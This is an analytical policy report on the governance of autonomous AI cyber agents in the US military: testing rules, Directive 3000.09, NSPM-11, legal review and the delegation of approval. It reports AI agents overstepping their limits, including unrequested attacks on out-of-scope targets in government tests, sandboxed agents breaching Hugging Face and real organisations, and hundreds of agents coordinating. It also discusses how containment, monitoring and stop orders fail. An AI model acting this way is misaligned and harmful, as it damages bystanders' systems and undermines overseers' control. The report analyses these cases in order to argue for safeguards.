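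In a second finding, based entirely on simulations, AISI reported on September 28 that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, separate software that detects and blocks dangerous hacking requests.

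OpenAI, by contrast, says that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope, and the company's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the model is less likely to take harmful actions such as getting around controls. In one OpenAI test, Sol went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the security company Socket, criticizes the launch announcement for leaving out the independent findings, which the accompanying system card did describe.

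Both sets of results can be right because the tests put the models in different situations. A model may respect a boundary when the approved route works but cross it when that route is blocked. The Institute's figure also depends on ability because it counts completed attacks, and Sol may have tried more often than it succeeded. The two models' ranking reversed when the test changed, so a commander cannot assume that a model with a low rate in one test will also have a low rate in an unfamiliar foreign network.

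### When containment fails

The July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was a failure of external restriction. OpenAI had put its agents in a sandbox for a cyber evaluation, but they breached outside parties' systems while pursuing a narrow test goal, according to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

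Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that three models were involved and that malicious software from one of them, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. These cases are strong evidence that experienced engineers can believe an agent is contained when it is not. They are weaker evidence about whether a model will obey an instruction, since a faulty setup let the agents reach real networks.

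Even a restriction that works limits only which systems the agent can reach, not what it does there. Blycha and colleagues describe an agent whose software lets it contact an approved supplier but doesn't stop it from placing an order above its spending limit. Similarly, an agent allowed to reach a hosting company's machine could disable the traffickers' service or every other customer's. Engineers can narrow the access by giving the agent a password for only one account, but an agent good at finding weaknesses might gain more access than the password gives.

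The power to stop an agent depends on noticing that something is wrong. The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI did not establish until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them. OpenAI had good reason to monitor its agents. A command whose agents deliberately hide their transmissions would find it harder to notice a problem.

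The target's defenders can also cut the link. Stuxnet's operators could send it updates through servers. In August 2010, Symantec stopped seeing new infections from Iran, most likely because Iran had blocked connections to those servers rather than because the program had stopped spreading. An order to stop sent through the servers would not have arrived. Making the agent's authority expire unless somebody renews it is safer, although it slows the operation somewhat and requires the transmissions that the Army wants to avoid.

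Just Security recommends testing AI systems on realistic ranges, monitoring them in real time, keeping tamper-proof logs, and building in ways for operators to constrain or shut them down. The recommendations are for private companies working under government control, but a military command would need the same safeguards. Logs would help investigators find out which limit failed, but they would not prevent the first mistake.

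### From laboratory tests to military tools

A military agent may exceed its scope more or less often than these models did. The laboratories were looking for failures, and the public learns of incidents but not of how many evaluations ended without one. The Army builds and trains its own agents, which may have fewer tools and closer supervision than a model in a test. The Institute was also unsure to what extent the models in its July evaluation recognized that they were acting against real people. An agent that mistook real people for part of an exercise might be more careful in an operation it knew to be real, but nobody has published a test of that.

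The results with the classifiers switched off are probably the relevant ones for military use, because a command that wants an agent to attack networks would need a version that does not refuse such work. The agents that left their scope were also doing the kind of job the Army has in mind, reaching a target by whatever route works. Outside the laboratory, more bystanders' systems lie along that route. Cyber Command wants to adopt frontier models quickly, and no public evidence shows that the Army's own agents stay within their scope any better.

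Combining limits helps most when they fail for different reasons. An agent that ignores its instructions and is capable enough to find another route may also be good at finding a flaw in the gateway. Blycha and colleagues therefore want their layers of safeguards to use different mechanisms and models.

A clean test record is also limited evidence that an agent will stay within its scope. If an agent does so in all of 100 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A command would need about 300 clean runs to lower that limit to 1 percent, and both figures assume that the test runs resemble the operation.

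## Testing and legal review before an autonomous cyber tool is used

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets rules for testing drones and missiles that pick their own targets and for who must approve them. The directive does not apply to autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so an AI agent that finds and disables foreign servers needs no testing or approval under it.

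### What the directive requires of other weapons

The directive sorts weapons by who chooses the target. An autonomous weapon can, once activated, "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. One formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but all tanks of one model are not. If the same test applied to cyber tools, an agent sent against the traffickers' server at a listed address would be semi-autonomous, while one sent against "any server the group uses" would be autonomous.

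Both kinds of weapon must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper in which "appropriate" is a flexible term, with no level that fits every weapon. People can exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without approving each strike. In June 2026 a defense official claimed in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive doesn't support this claim, because it sets out how officials can approve weapons that choose targets on their own.

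The testing rules are more demanding. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behavior. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get more input from an operator. Under that rule, an agent in the hospital case that found the Mexican server idle and the traffickers' software in a third country would have to stop or ask an operator for input.

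Most autonomous weapons also need a senior review. The Pentagon's policy chief, its research chief and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. Before troops receive it, the policy chief, the acquisition chief and the Vice Chairman must approve it again. They check the test results, the risk to anything that is not a target, and the legal review. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets requires a new review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

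How often the Pentagon has used the senior review is unclear. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to go through it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of questions to the Pentagon about how it was carrying out the revised directive.

Evidence also suggests that the department does not always follow its wider AI rules. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project after deployment. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's six responsible AI tenets from 2021.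 The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. But the department had also not finished 29 of the 64 actions in its responsible AI plan as of April 2026, according to UA.News' *GAO*, which relays a Defense News report. Under Directive 3000.09, an AI weapon must be consistent with that plan to be approved.

### Why cyber tools are outside it

The original 2012 directive also excluded cyber systems, and the Pentagon kept the exclusion when it revised the directive in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who ran the department's emerging capabilities policy office, told reporters that "a number of different policies" already governed how the department develops and uses cyber systems, and that it did not consider a cyber requirement necessary "at this time", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*.

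That reason for the exclusion was stronger in 2012. A month before the first directive came out, President Obama had signed PPD-20, which required White House review of proposed operations except in emergencies. A tool that commanders could rarely use without such a review arguably needed less scrutiny of its own. NSPM-13 removed much of that protection in 2018 by letting the Secretary of Defense approve operations, but the exclusion stayed the same.

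There is also a practical case for the exclusion. A cyber tool often depends on a weakness that the target's owner could fix any day, so it might stop working before three of the Pentagon's busiest officials finished reviewing it. The directive separately leaves out systems that are not weapons, so firewalls and antivirus programs would probably stay outside it even without the cyber exclusion. The argument that a cyber requirement would cover all of them is therefore less convincing.

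The case against excluding cyber tools starts from the directive's own definition, which depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should cover any agent that can select and engage targets by itself, including software that only directs other weapons. The paper is mostly about drones and their command-and-control software, but its reasoning also applies to an agent that erases a server's disks, since the paper would include any military agent whose actions can lead to destruction. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favors updating the existing terms instead. Neither change would bring cyber tools under the directive unless the drafters also deleted the exclusion, which is in a separate paragraph.

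Deleting it might still not subject cyber agents to senior review. The directive exempts from that review autonomous weapons that apply "non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets" in line with a separate policy on non-lethal weapons. Disabling a criminal server looks much like this kind of force, although lawyers could dispute whether the separate policy covers cyber tools at all. An exempt agent would still have to meet the rules on testing, legal review and human judgment, which probably matter more for an agent than senior review does.

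### What NSPM-11 changed

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026. Of its four pillars, assurance comes closest to a testing rule for cyber agents. It requires national security agencies to make sure that "all AI technologies adopted" are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to test them rigorously. It has no exception for cyber tools.

The White House memorandum defines robustness and controllability in ways that would be hard for some cyber agents to meet. A robust system maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including conditions it wasn't intended for. People can watch how a controllable system works and what results it produces, and can step in to correct it. Taken literally, the controllability definition would rule out the silent or unconnected operation that the Army wants from ECHOTRIBBLE. But the memorandum doesn't set a pass mark, name an official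 who must refuse a system that fails, or create any right enforceable in court.

The accountability pillar is narrower than its name suggests. It forbids using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and it makes commanders answerable for "these obligations". The obligations mostly protect Americans, so the pillar does little to protect a foreign hospital. Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, reads the memorandum's language on accountability more broadly, as an attempt to keep a human chain of command responsible for military AI, though he adds that this depends on whether anyone trusts the administration to carry it out. In a separate essay, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency, makes a more useful point for cyber agents, that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it (Nguyen and Horowitz,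 in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*).

The memorandum gave the Secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. White House officials review the methods before publication, and the agencies will publish them only "where appropriate". The memorandum also calls for a test range for national security AI, if Congress provides the money.

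Three other documents were due within 90 days, by September 3:

- An updated Directive 3000.09, which the Secretary must then review every year.
- A policy on governing AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes military command systems and equipment built into weapons, and so probably an Army cyber agent. The policy should follow the government's civilian AI rules as far as is appropriate.
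- A classified annex on "sensitive national security issues".

As of early December 2026, the latest known public version of Directive 3000.09 was from 2023, and it excludes cyber tools. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline for an update, or it may have finished one and kept it private, though it published both earlier versions. Congress should know which, because a 2023 law requires the Secretary to tell the defense committees of any change within 30 days, as the Congressional Research Service notes. NSPM-11 doesn't require the Pentagon to keep or drop the cyber exclusion. But the update must ensure that AI systems respect "operational authorities", which is at least a reason to discuss tools that commanders use under delegated approval.

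Senators are working on their own rules before the directive is updated. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported in July on a committee's version. According to NOTUS, the Senate's defense bill would write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law. It would also bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the bill does not define.

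NSPM-11 also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's October 2024 directive on the same subject. That memorandum's companion framework banned some uses of AI, such as removing a human from decisions on launching nuclear weapons or tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights. For other uses, which it called high-impact, the framework required agencies to assess the risks, test in realistic conditions and keep humans overseeing the system. These uses included malicious software that may write or rewrite itself without human oversight in ways that risk unintended effects, particularly on critical infrastructure.

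That describes ECHOTRIBBLE's self-building agents fairly well. NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework, six weeks before the public notice that invited companies to propose the tool. No public evidence connects the two events. Horowitz finds more continuity than change between the two memoranda, while EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) describes the new one's treatment of rights as "lip service". Horowitz may be right about most military AI, but for self-rewriting malware a general requirement has replaced a specific public one.

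### The legal review that remains

Cyber tools still need legal review even though Directive 3000.09 excludes them. The department's law-of-war directive and its main acquisition directive require lawyers to review a weapon before the military acquires it, and 3000.09 only adds to such rules. Congress evidently expects these reviews for cyber weapons, because it requires quarterly reports on the results.

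In a weapons review, lawyers judge the weapon in its normal, expected use. They ask whether any treaty or rule bans it, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target. Other lawyers later conduct the review Ney described, which judges a particular operation, including its target and likely harm, because a lawful weapon can still be used in an unlawful attack.

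Lawyers must first decide whether the software is a weapon. Under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, not every cyber capability is one, and the services' regulations determine which capabilities need a review. An unusually clear 2011 Air Force instruction required a legal review of software meant to disrupt, degrade or destroy an adversary's systems or data, even if the software was not a weapon in the ordinary sense. It exempted tools meant only to gain access for collecting data.

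That distinction suits a conventional tool, because its developers fix its purpose when they write it. An agent that can break into a network to copy files may also be able to delete them, and a single sentence in its instructions could determine which it does. A service could acquire such an agent for spying, skip the review, and later give it a destructive goal. To prevent this, lawyers would have to classify an agent by what it can do with the access and tools it has, and review it again whenever a command gives it a more destructive kind of task.

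### Whether a review holds when the agent's methods vary

Reviewers of a tool like Stuxnet could read the conditions in its code and test it on a copy of the target. If the copy matched the target, the tool would behave much the same way in the operation. An AI agent, however, may take a different route on each run, even against the same network. The table compares what a review before use can establish for each kind of tool.

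| What reviewers examine | Fixed tool | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| How it recognizes the target | They read the condition | They sample how the model applies a description |
| How it does damage | They test the code that will run | They can test a locked tool, but not code that the agent writes later |
| Its route | They check the planned route | They can check only the limits on where it may go |
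| Harm to others | They estimate it from the known effect | They get a spread of results from many runs |
| What counts as a new version | A change to the code | Also a new model, new instructions or new access |

Directive 3000.09 would not solve this problem even if it covered cyber tools. Its rules on testing after changes rely on "operating states", variables that describe the system's condition at a given time, and on a chart of how the system moves between them. When an official so directs, testers must examine each new state. This works for a missile that is searching, tracking or homing. But an agent's next step depends on everything it has read so far, so the number of possible states is practically unlimited, and it can enter a new one without anybody changing the software. Testers can therefore examine only a sample of its states.

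Test runs can miss methods that an agent rarely uses. If an agent uses a method in one run out of a hundred, there is a 37 percent chance that 100 independent test runs never show it. Reviewers who looked only at those runs would then not know to ask whether the method was lawful. Over 200 operations, the agent would use it about twice on average.

More testing is affordable. If a command wanted 300 runs on each of 20 kinds of network, the 6,000 runs would cost about $1 million and take about 39 days on 100 copies of the ranges, at the median cost and duration of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy. Building the ranges would be harder. Zero Energy alone took the UK AI Security Institute five months to build, and a range modeled on a foreign military network would depend on what intelligence agencies know about that network. The command would also have to repeat the runs for each new model,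 because the Institute's scope tests gave quite different results for two models from the same company.

Commanders could also learn from exercises. CSIS recommends using command-and-control agents in training from the start and analyzing after each mission where the software fails and what risks it carries. It also wants the people responsible for a mission to define good performance before they deploy the agent. This approach is sensible and would give lawyers better evidence than a one-time test. But CSIS also urges the military to start experimenting now and warns that indefinite caution has drawbacks. A surprising result that is acceptable in an exercise on an American range is often unacceptable in an operation in a foreign network.

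A weapon is unlawful if nobody can direct it at a specific military target, but the law does not specify how often an agent may stray before it fails that test. Even with good statistics, a reviewer would have to decide whether an agent that strays 2 percent of the time is more like a missile that sometimes misses or a weapon that nobody really controls. The answer probably depends on what the agent does when it strays, since erasing the wrong machine is far more serious than reaching it and stopping.

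A legal review can stay largely valid if it covers the agent's limits instead of its methods. Lawyers could approve one locked disabling tool, one version of the model, and a list of networks that a gateway enforces, on condition that the agent does no damage by any other means. The agent could then vary its route within those limits without needing a new review. Lawyers could not give the same assurance for an agent that builds its own versions of the tool for new devices, because the code that does the damage would not exist at the time of the review.

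The Pentagon's published software rules also lean toward human review. An instruction that took effect on September 8 treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" and requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction covers software development and may not apply to code that an agent writes during an operation. If it did, an agent could not rebuild itself on an enemy's laptop, because no reviewer would be there.

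Other changes favor speed. On September 28, Secretary Hegseth ordered that legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the necessary information. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. The order doesn't apply to cyber tools, but the effect of a similar rule for them would depend on what counts as a material change. For an agent, that would have to include a new model from the supplier and, arguably, use on a kind of network that the testers never tried.

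The September instruction also requires software teams to record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. An investigator could use that record to check that the agent a command launched was the one lawyers had reviewed. The record would not show what the agent wrote or did after launch. ECHOTRIBBLE's agents would erase themselves when they finished, so unless they first sent back that information, nobody could compare their work with the limits in the review.

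## How far down the chain of command approval can move

Lawyers may clear an agent for use, but someone still has to approve each operation that uses it. In 2018 Brigadier General Grynkewich thought it would be a while before this approval authority moved much below the combatant commanders. Some officers now argue that it has to move lower because officials in Washington cannot keep up with operations that last minutes or hours.

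Speed justifies moving approval down less often than one might expect. If a response must finish in four seconds, both a captain and the Secretary are too slow to approve it. Somebody has to decide beforehand, and a senior official can do that as well as a junior one. An operation that lasts most of a day, as GPT-6.2 Astra's usually did in the British tests, would leave even the Secretary time to answer a few questions. Moving approval down helps most when a commander has perhaps half an hour. An AI agent probably cannot hold delegated power in its own right, so the lowest possible approver is a person, such as a team leader. Whether a team leader should have that power depends on what senior officials check that a team leader could not.

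### What higher review checks

Reviewers look at harm to people and systems other than the target. *Liberating Cyber Offense* (McGhee 2016) gives the example of an attack on a power plant. Planners have to work out who else would lose electricity, including hospitals and religious sites on a no-strike list, which can take weeks or months of probing and mapping. McGhee, who had been a lawyer for the Air Force's cyber headquarters, wrote the paper when PPD-20 still sent most offensive operations to the President or the Secretary for approval.

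The United States can also lose intelligence because of an operation. Once the owners of a system notice damage, they look for the intruder and close the way in, which also shuts out any spies using it. In 2008 American military hackers shut down a web forum that the CIA and the Saudi government had set up to watch extremists, The Washington Post reported in 2010. Commanders in Iraq believed that extremists were using the forum to plan attacks on American troops, but the CIA objected to losing it. The operation also accidentally disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas, so it involved deconfliction and diplomacy. Officials from several agencies had argued over the plan beforehand, which suggests that senior reviewers can weigh competing interests without being good at predicting the damage.

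A newly found software flaw raises a different problem, because the government can either keep it secret and use it or tell the manufacturer, who can fix it for everyone, Americans included. Under a charter the White House published in 2017, a board of officials from several agencies weighs these interests for newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known. NotPetya shows why other agencies have a stake in the choice. It spread partly through a Windows flaw that, according to press accounts, the NSA had kept for its own use until somebody stole and published its tool. The board's deadlines run in business days, but an agent that found a new flaw during an operation could use it within minutes, and each use would give the target's defenders a chance to record the method and copy it.

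People can do part of each check before launch. The table separates that part from the facts that only turn up during the operation.

| Check | What reviewers can settle in advance | What may depend on the agent's discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to others | The effect on a known machine, and a list of systems to leave alone | Whether the machine also runs a clinic's appointments |
| Lost intelligence | Which tools and ways in the operation may expose | Whether another American agency is watching the same machine |
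| Deconfliction | Clearance for listed networks and dates | Whether an ally is working in a network nobody listed |
| Diplomatic cost | The countries where the operation may have effects | Whether the route or the target is in some other country |
| New software flaw | Which known flaws the agent may use | Whether to use a flaw that nobody had reported |

A team leader could judge some of the facts in the right-hand column, such as the clinic's appointments, if the agent reported them. Others depend on secrets that few people are allowed to know. The CIA, for example, would not tell every team which foreign machines it is watching. A central register could check a target in seconds and protect those secrets by returning only "clear" or "not clear", though the agent would need a connection to it. Someone has to judge the diplomatic damage and the new flaw on behalf of the whole government,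 which a team leader probably could not do.

### Twelve hundred decisions an hour

If 200 agents each needed human approval for one decision every 10 minutes, people would have to rule on 1,200 decisions an hour. Two hundred is a plausible number, since around 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

| Decisions that people review | Time for each | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|
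| All 1,200 | 3 minutes | 60 |
| All 1,200 | 10 seconds | Fewer than 4 |
| One in 50, or 24 an hour | 15 minutes | 6 |

Real figures would be higher because decisions arrive unevenly and people take breaks. Cyber Command's operating force has roughly 6,200 people in 135 teams, or about 46 per team, according to Neslony (2026) in *Cyber Operations Aren't Slow*. Sixty reviewers per shift would be more than a whole team. They would also need to understand what the agents were proposing. Neslony, a retiring Air Force officer with more than 20 years in offensive cyber operations, counts only dozens of people in the force who can build tools and adapt them as conditions change. Those people are best able to judge an unfamiliar route into a network, and reviewing could occupy most of them.

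Moving approval down the chain removes the wait for a distant headquarters and the queue at a single desk, but it does not reduce the review work. If ten teams each supervised 20 agents, each team would need six reviewers, for the same total of 60. A command can reduce the number of reviewers only by asking them fewer questions or giving them less time for each.

### Automation bias and ten-second reviews

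A reviewer with ten seconds can read about 40 words, so they will mostly see the agent's own summary and have to decide whether to trust it.

People tend to trust automated advice too much, a habit known as automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. The students with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that it failed to flag, and sometimes followed its wrong advice even though other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it. The students were not trained officers, but the Patriot crews in 2003 were trained soldiers and behaved in much the same way.

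Experience with AI seems to help only past a certain point. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly reluctant to follow its advice. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. Giving a command's reviewers a short course might therefore make overreliance worse.

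An Israeli intelligence officer told +972 Magazine in 2024 that reviewers spent about 20 seconds deciding whether to approve each person marked as a target by a system called Lavender, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military rejected this account and said that its analysts examine targets independently.

Shortening reviews could let many more bad decisions through. If 1 percent of the 1,200 decisions were bad, reviewers would face 12 bad ones an hour. Over a 15-hour operation, reviewers who had three minutes per decision and caught 90 percent of the bad ones would miss 18. Reviewers who had ten seconds and caught 30 percent would miss 126. Nobody has published real catch rates for reviewers of cyber agents, so these figures only illustrate the trade-off between faster reviews and fewer missed decisions.

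A command could measure how often its reviewers catch errors by slipping proposals it knows to be wrong into their queue. Airport security agencies similarly insert false images of weapons into X-ray screeners' work. It would also help to show reviewers information that did not come from the agent, such as another agency's record of who owns the machine. A second reviewer adds little if both reviewers see only the agent's summary.

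### Army Cyber Command's governance board

The other way to shorten the queue is to let agents do some tasks without asking for approval. At Army Cyber Command, a governance board decides which tasks qualify, as Ceder reported. The command's leaders also meet daily to set the agents' guardrails and ask whether a human or an agent should answer for each risk, according to AFCEA. For now, the command treats each agent like a basic human operator and limits what it can do, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

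The board seems to decide by type of task, not by operation. If it lets agents sort network records on their own, that permission could cover the task every time it comes up. Software then does the work, while a headquarters under a three-star general still decides whether to allow it. This is a sensible way to handle 1,200 decisions an hour, because officers can spend a week on a choice that then applies thousands of times, though any mistake in that choice is repeated just as often.

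The board's criteria are not public, and neither is whether its permissions extend to foreign networks. The U.S. Army's *Forging the Future* described an AI Governance Board at the command in 2025 with responsibility for ethics and compliance, but it may not be the same body. Whatever its membership, the board can only distribute risk within approvals that the command already has, so it could not let an agent act against a machine that the Secretary had not approved.

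Deciding by task is also flawed because the same task carries very different risks in different places. Looking for weak passwords is routine on the Army's own computers, but on a foreign hospital's computers it could lock the doctors out. Burak Oktenli, who studies authority in autonomous systems, argues in writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point that autonomy should depend on what the action touches. An agent could act alone when the stakes are low and the effect is reversible, but a person would have to approve anything that risked irreversible harm. A mechanism outside the AI model would enforce this by making the system act, hand over to a human, hold, or abort. If no approval came within a set time, the system would abort.

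Aborting by default is the best part of the proposal. Oktenli points out that when an agent acts by default, any step it finishes before a person can intervene has in practice happened without authority, leaving the commander with the consequences of a decision they never made. Under his rule, slow review delays the operation and may lose the target, but it does not produce an unapproved attack.

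The mechanism still depends on identifying the machines the agent is acting on. Nobody has a complete list of the critical machines on foreign networks, so a careful designer would treat any unidentified machine as critical. If a third of the 1,200 hourly decisions involved such machines, people would have to review 400 an hour, which would take 20 reviewers at three minutes per decision. Oktenli also warns that a series of steps that each look harmless can produce a harmful result, which a check on single actions would miss. An agent might copy a password, open a connection, and change a backup schedule, and only the three together would leave a hospital unable to recover its records. A reviewer who looked at the whole plan once an hour might notice more than one who approved every step.

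### The case for delegating to subordinates

People who want approval at lower levels of command usually begin with the harm caused by delay. Neslony describes a call about an American aid worker whom an al-Qaeda-affiliated group had seized and was about to move. Special operations forces needed her location within 30 minutes, and he thinks that should be the standard for cyber support in a crisis. He writes that when Cyber Command took months to contribute to the campaign against the Islamic State, senior leaders concluded that cyber was slow and began planning without it.

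Neslony models his solution on the joint terminal attack controller, a specialist who travels with ground troops and may call in airstrikes. Senior officers set the rules of engagement in advance, and the controller uses delegated authority within them. Neslony wants cyber operators to work the same way, with pre-approved authorities that fit the regional commander's plan. He accepts that some cyber operations will need higher approval, as some airstrikes do, but wants that to be the exception.

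McGhee made a similar complaint ten years earlier. A commander who wanted to cut off an enemy's electricity could probably order a raid or an airstrike on the power plant without asking anyone higher. To switch the plant off through its network, the commander needed an execute order that allowed cyber operations, the plant on a targeting list, operators who had already prepared the network, and clearance from other agencies. The airstrike would destroy the plant and perhaps kill people, while the cyber operation might be reversible. Requiring higher approval for the gentler method makes more sense when other risks are considered. An airstrike does not use up a secret flaw or cut off another agency's sources, and its effects rarely spread to a third country.

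Military doctrine also favors delegation. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* describes mission command as a decentralized approach in which subordinate leaders follow their commander's intent. According to a War on the Rocks essay on its history, the approach returned to favor after 2012 because centralized control had failed to keep pace in Iraq and Afghanistan. An officer follows this doctrine by continuing an approved operation when the plan no longer fits, without consulting headquarters first.

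Some writers extend this to AI agents. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* argues that a commander can delegate control to a machine while keeping command. In War on the Rocks, an officer who has led cyber missions goes further and urges the Pentagon to organize agents as subordinates and let them pursue a commander's intent when they lose contact. His evidence comes partly from a hobby project, in which he runs dozens of agents on computers in his basement to find underpriced AI hardware before scalpers do. He insists that humans must own every authority and every risk, because no order can make an agent accountable.

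His account includes a good reason for caution. In all six attempts, Claude Mythos Preview solved a robotics task that METR rates at 30 hours of human work, but it failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander who knows that a captain can run a long operation can safely assume that the captain can also do simple things, and so trusts the captain with situations they haven't discussed. That assumption fails for a model with such uneven abilities. The officer proposes qualifying agents task by task, which helps with the tasks on the list but does little for unexpected situations, such as encountering a hospital.

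### Preparation and the wider view

Neslony's hostage story does not quite fit the argument for lower approval. The troops needed to find somebody, and government rules treat that kind of intelligence collection separately from damaging a system. He also attributes much of the delay to how Cyber Command built its force. Most operators can use only tools that a few developers have made in advance. Operations stall when those tools do not fit the target, and no change in approval would fix that.

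McGhee found that preparing a cyber operation took longer than planning a conventional strike, even where an execute order already existed. Operators must first understand the target's network and often get inside it. They have to keep repeating this work because the network's owners update it, switch machines off or put civilian services on them. The target may therefore no longer match the description in a permission given in advance.

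Lennart Maschmeyer argues that the slowness is inherent to cyber operations. Drawing on five major Russian operations against Ukraine, Modern War Institute's *The Myth of Cyberwar and the Realities of Subversion* concludes that cyber operations cannot combine speed, intensity and control. A reply in Lawfare objected that this ignores several important factors. Neslony agrees that Cyber Command has worked under this trade-off but attributes it to the command's design. He points to the few developers who can write tools during an operation, which he says lets them achieve speed, control and intensity together.

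If Neslony is right, AI agents could change the answer on approval. Suppose preparation takes 30 days and approval takes three. Abolishing approval would save 9 percent of the total time. If agents cut preparation to one day, the same three days of approval would take up 75 percent. The British tests give some reason to expect such a cut, although nobody was defending the network. The argument that preparation is the slow part was strong in 2016 but gets weaker as agents improve.

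The argument that small units see too little applies at any speed. A team inside one foreign network knows that network in detail but sees almost nothing of the CIA's sources, the State Department's negotiations or allies' operations, and a private company working for the government would see even less. Better agents do not give the team that view, and they may make the problem worse, because a team with 20 agents will touch more networks, each of which could contain somebody else's operation. David Krueger, a machine learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, has a more basic objection. He told Biddle that giving autonomous systems a mandate to neutralize threats is "incredibly dangerous" because AI systems have already knowingly attacked systems that were not their targets.

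Pre-approval by senior officials partly answers the objection that teams lack a wider view, as long as someone keeps the approval up to date. The regional commander's staff could clear a set of networks with other agencies each week, and a team could then act within that set in minutes. Neslony's proposal probably amounts to this in practice. People who can see other agencies' work would still choose the networks, and the team would decide when to act. Some targets would have moved since the last clearance, and the team would have to ask again or give them up.

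### Treating delay as a risk

Secretary Hegseth's September memo on counter-drone weapons, which capped legal reviews of the weapons at 10 days, also requires officials who handle requests for them to treat delay as an operational risk (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). Commanders are to weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using the weapon. According to ExecutiveGov, anyone who rejects a request must send a signed explanation to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, and a requester who gets no answer within 30 days must tell the Secretary's front office. Under a corrected copy dated November 5, officials must record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

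The memo makes refusing more work than approving. An official who refuses has to write a justification that reaches a task force, and the published accounts describe no similar requirement for an official who approves something harmful. That may be reasonable when a drone is flying over an American base and the commander can see it. In cyber operations, the harm from a bad approval often falls on people the approver never hears from, such as a foreign hospital's patients or a CIA officer who has lost a source. A rule that counted only delays would push officials to approve operations for reasons unrelated to the operations themselves.

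Some of the memo's other ideas would transfer better to cyber operations. Officials must issue interim or time-limited approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, and a commander may rely on a clearance another service has already given for the same equipment and use. A cyber command could copy the interim approvals fairly easily. Relying on another service's clearance would need more care because two networks that look alike may have different owners and bystanders. The memo does not change the rules on when troops may use counter-drone weapons, so it is evidence of how Hegseth thinks about delay, not of a shift in who may approve an attack.

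On September 30, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters for unmanned and robotic systems, with a one-year preparatory project that would put "decisions and dollars closer to frontline units" (Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026)). He was referring to decisions about buying equipment. Creating a combatant command requires action by Congress, and the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill in June that would authorize one for autonomous systems, as MeriTalk reported.

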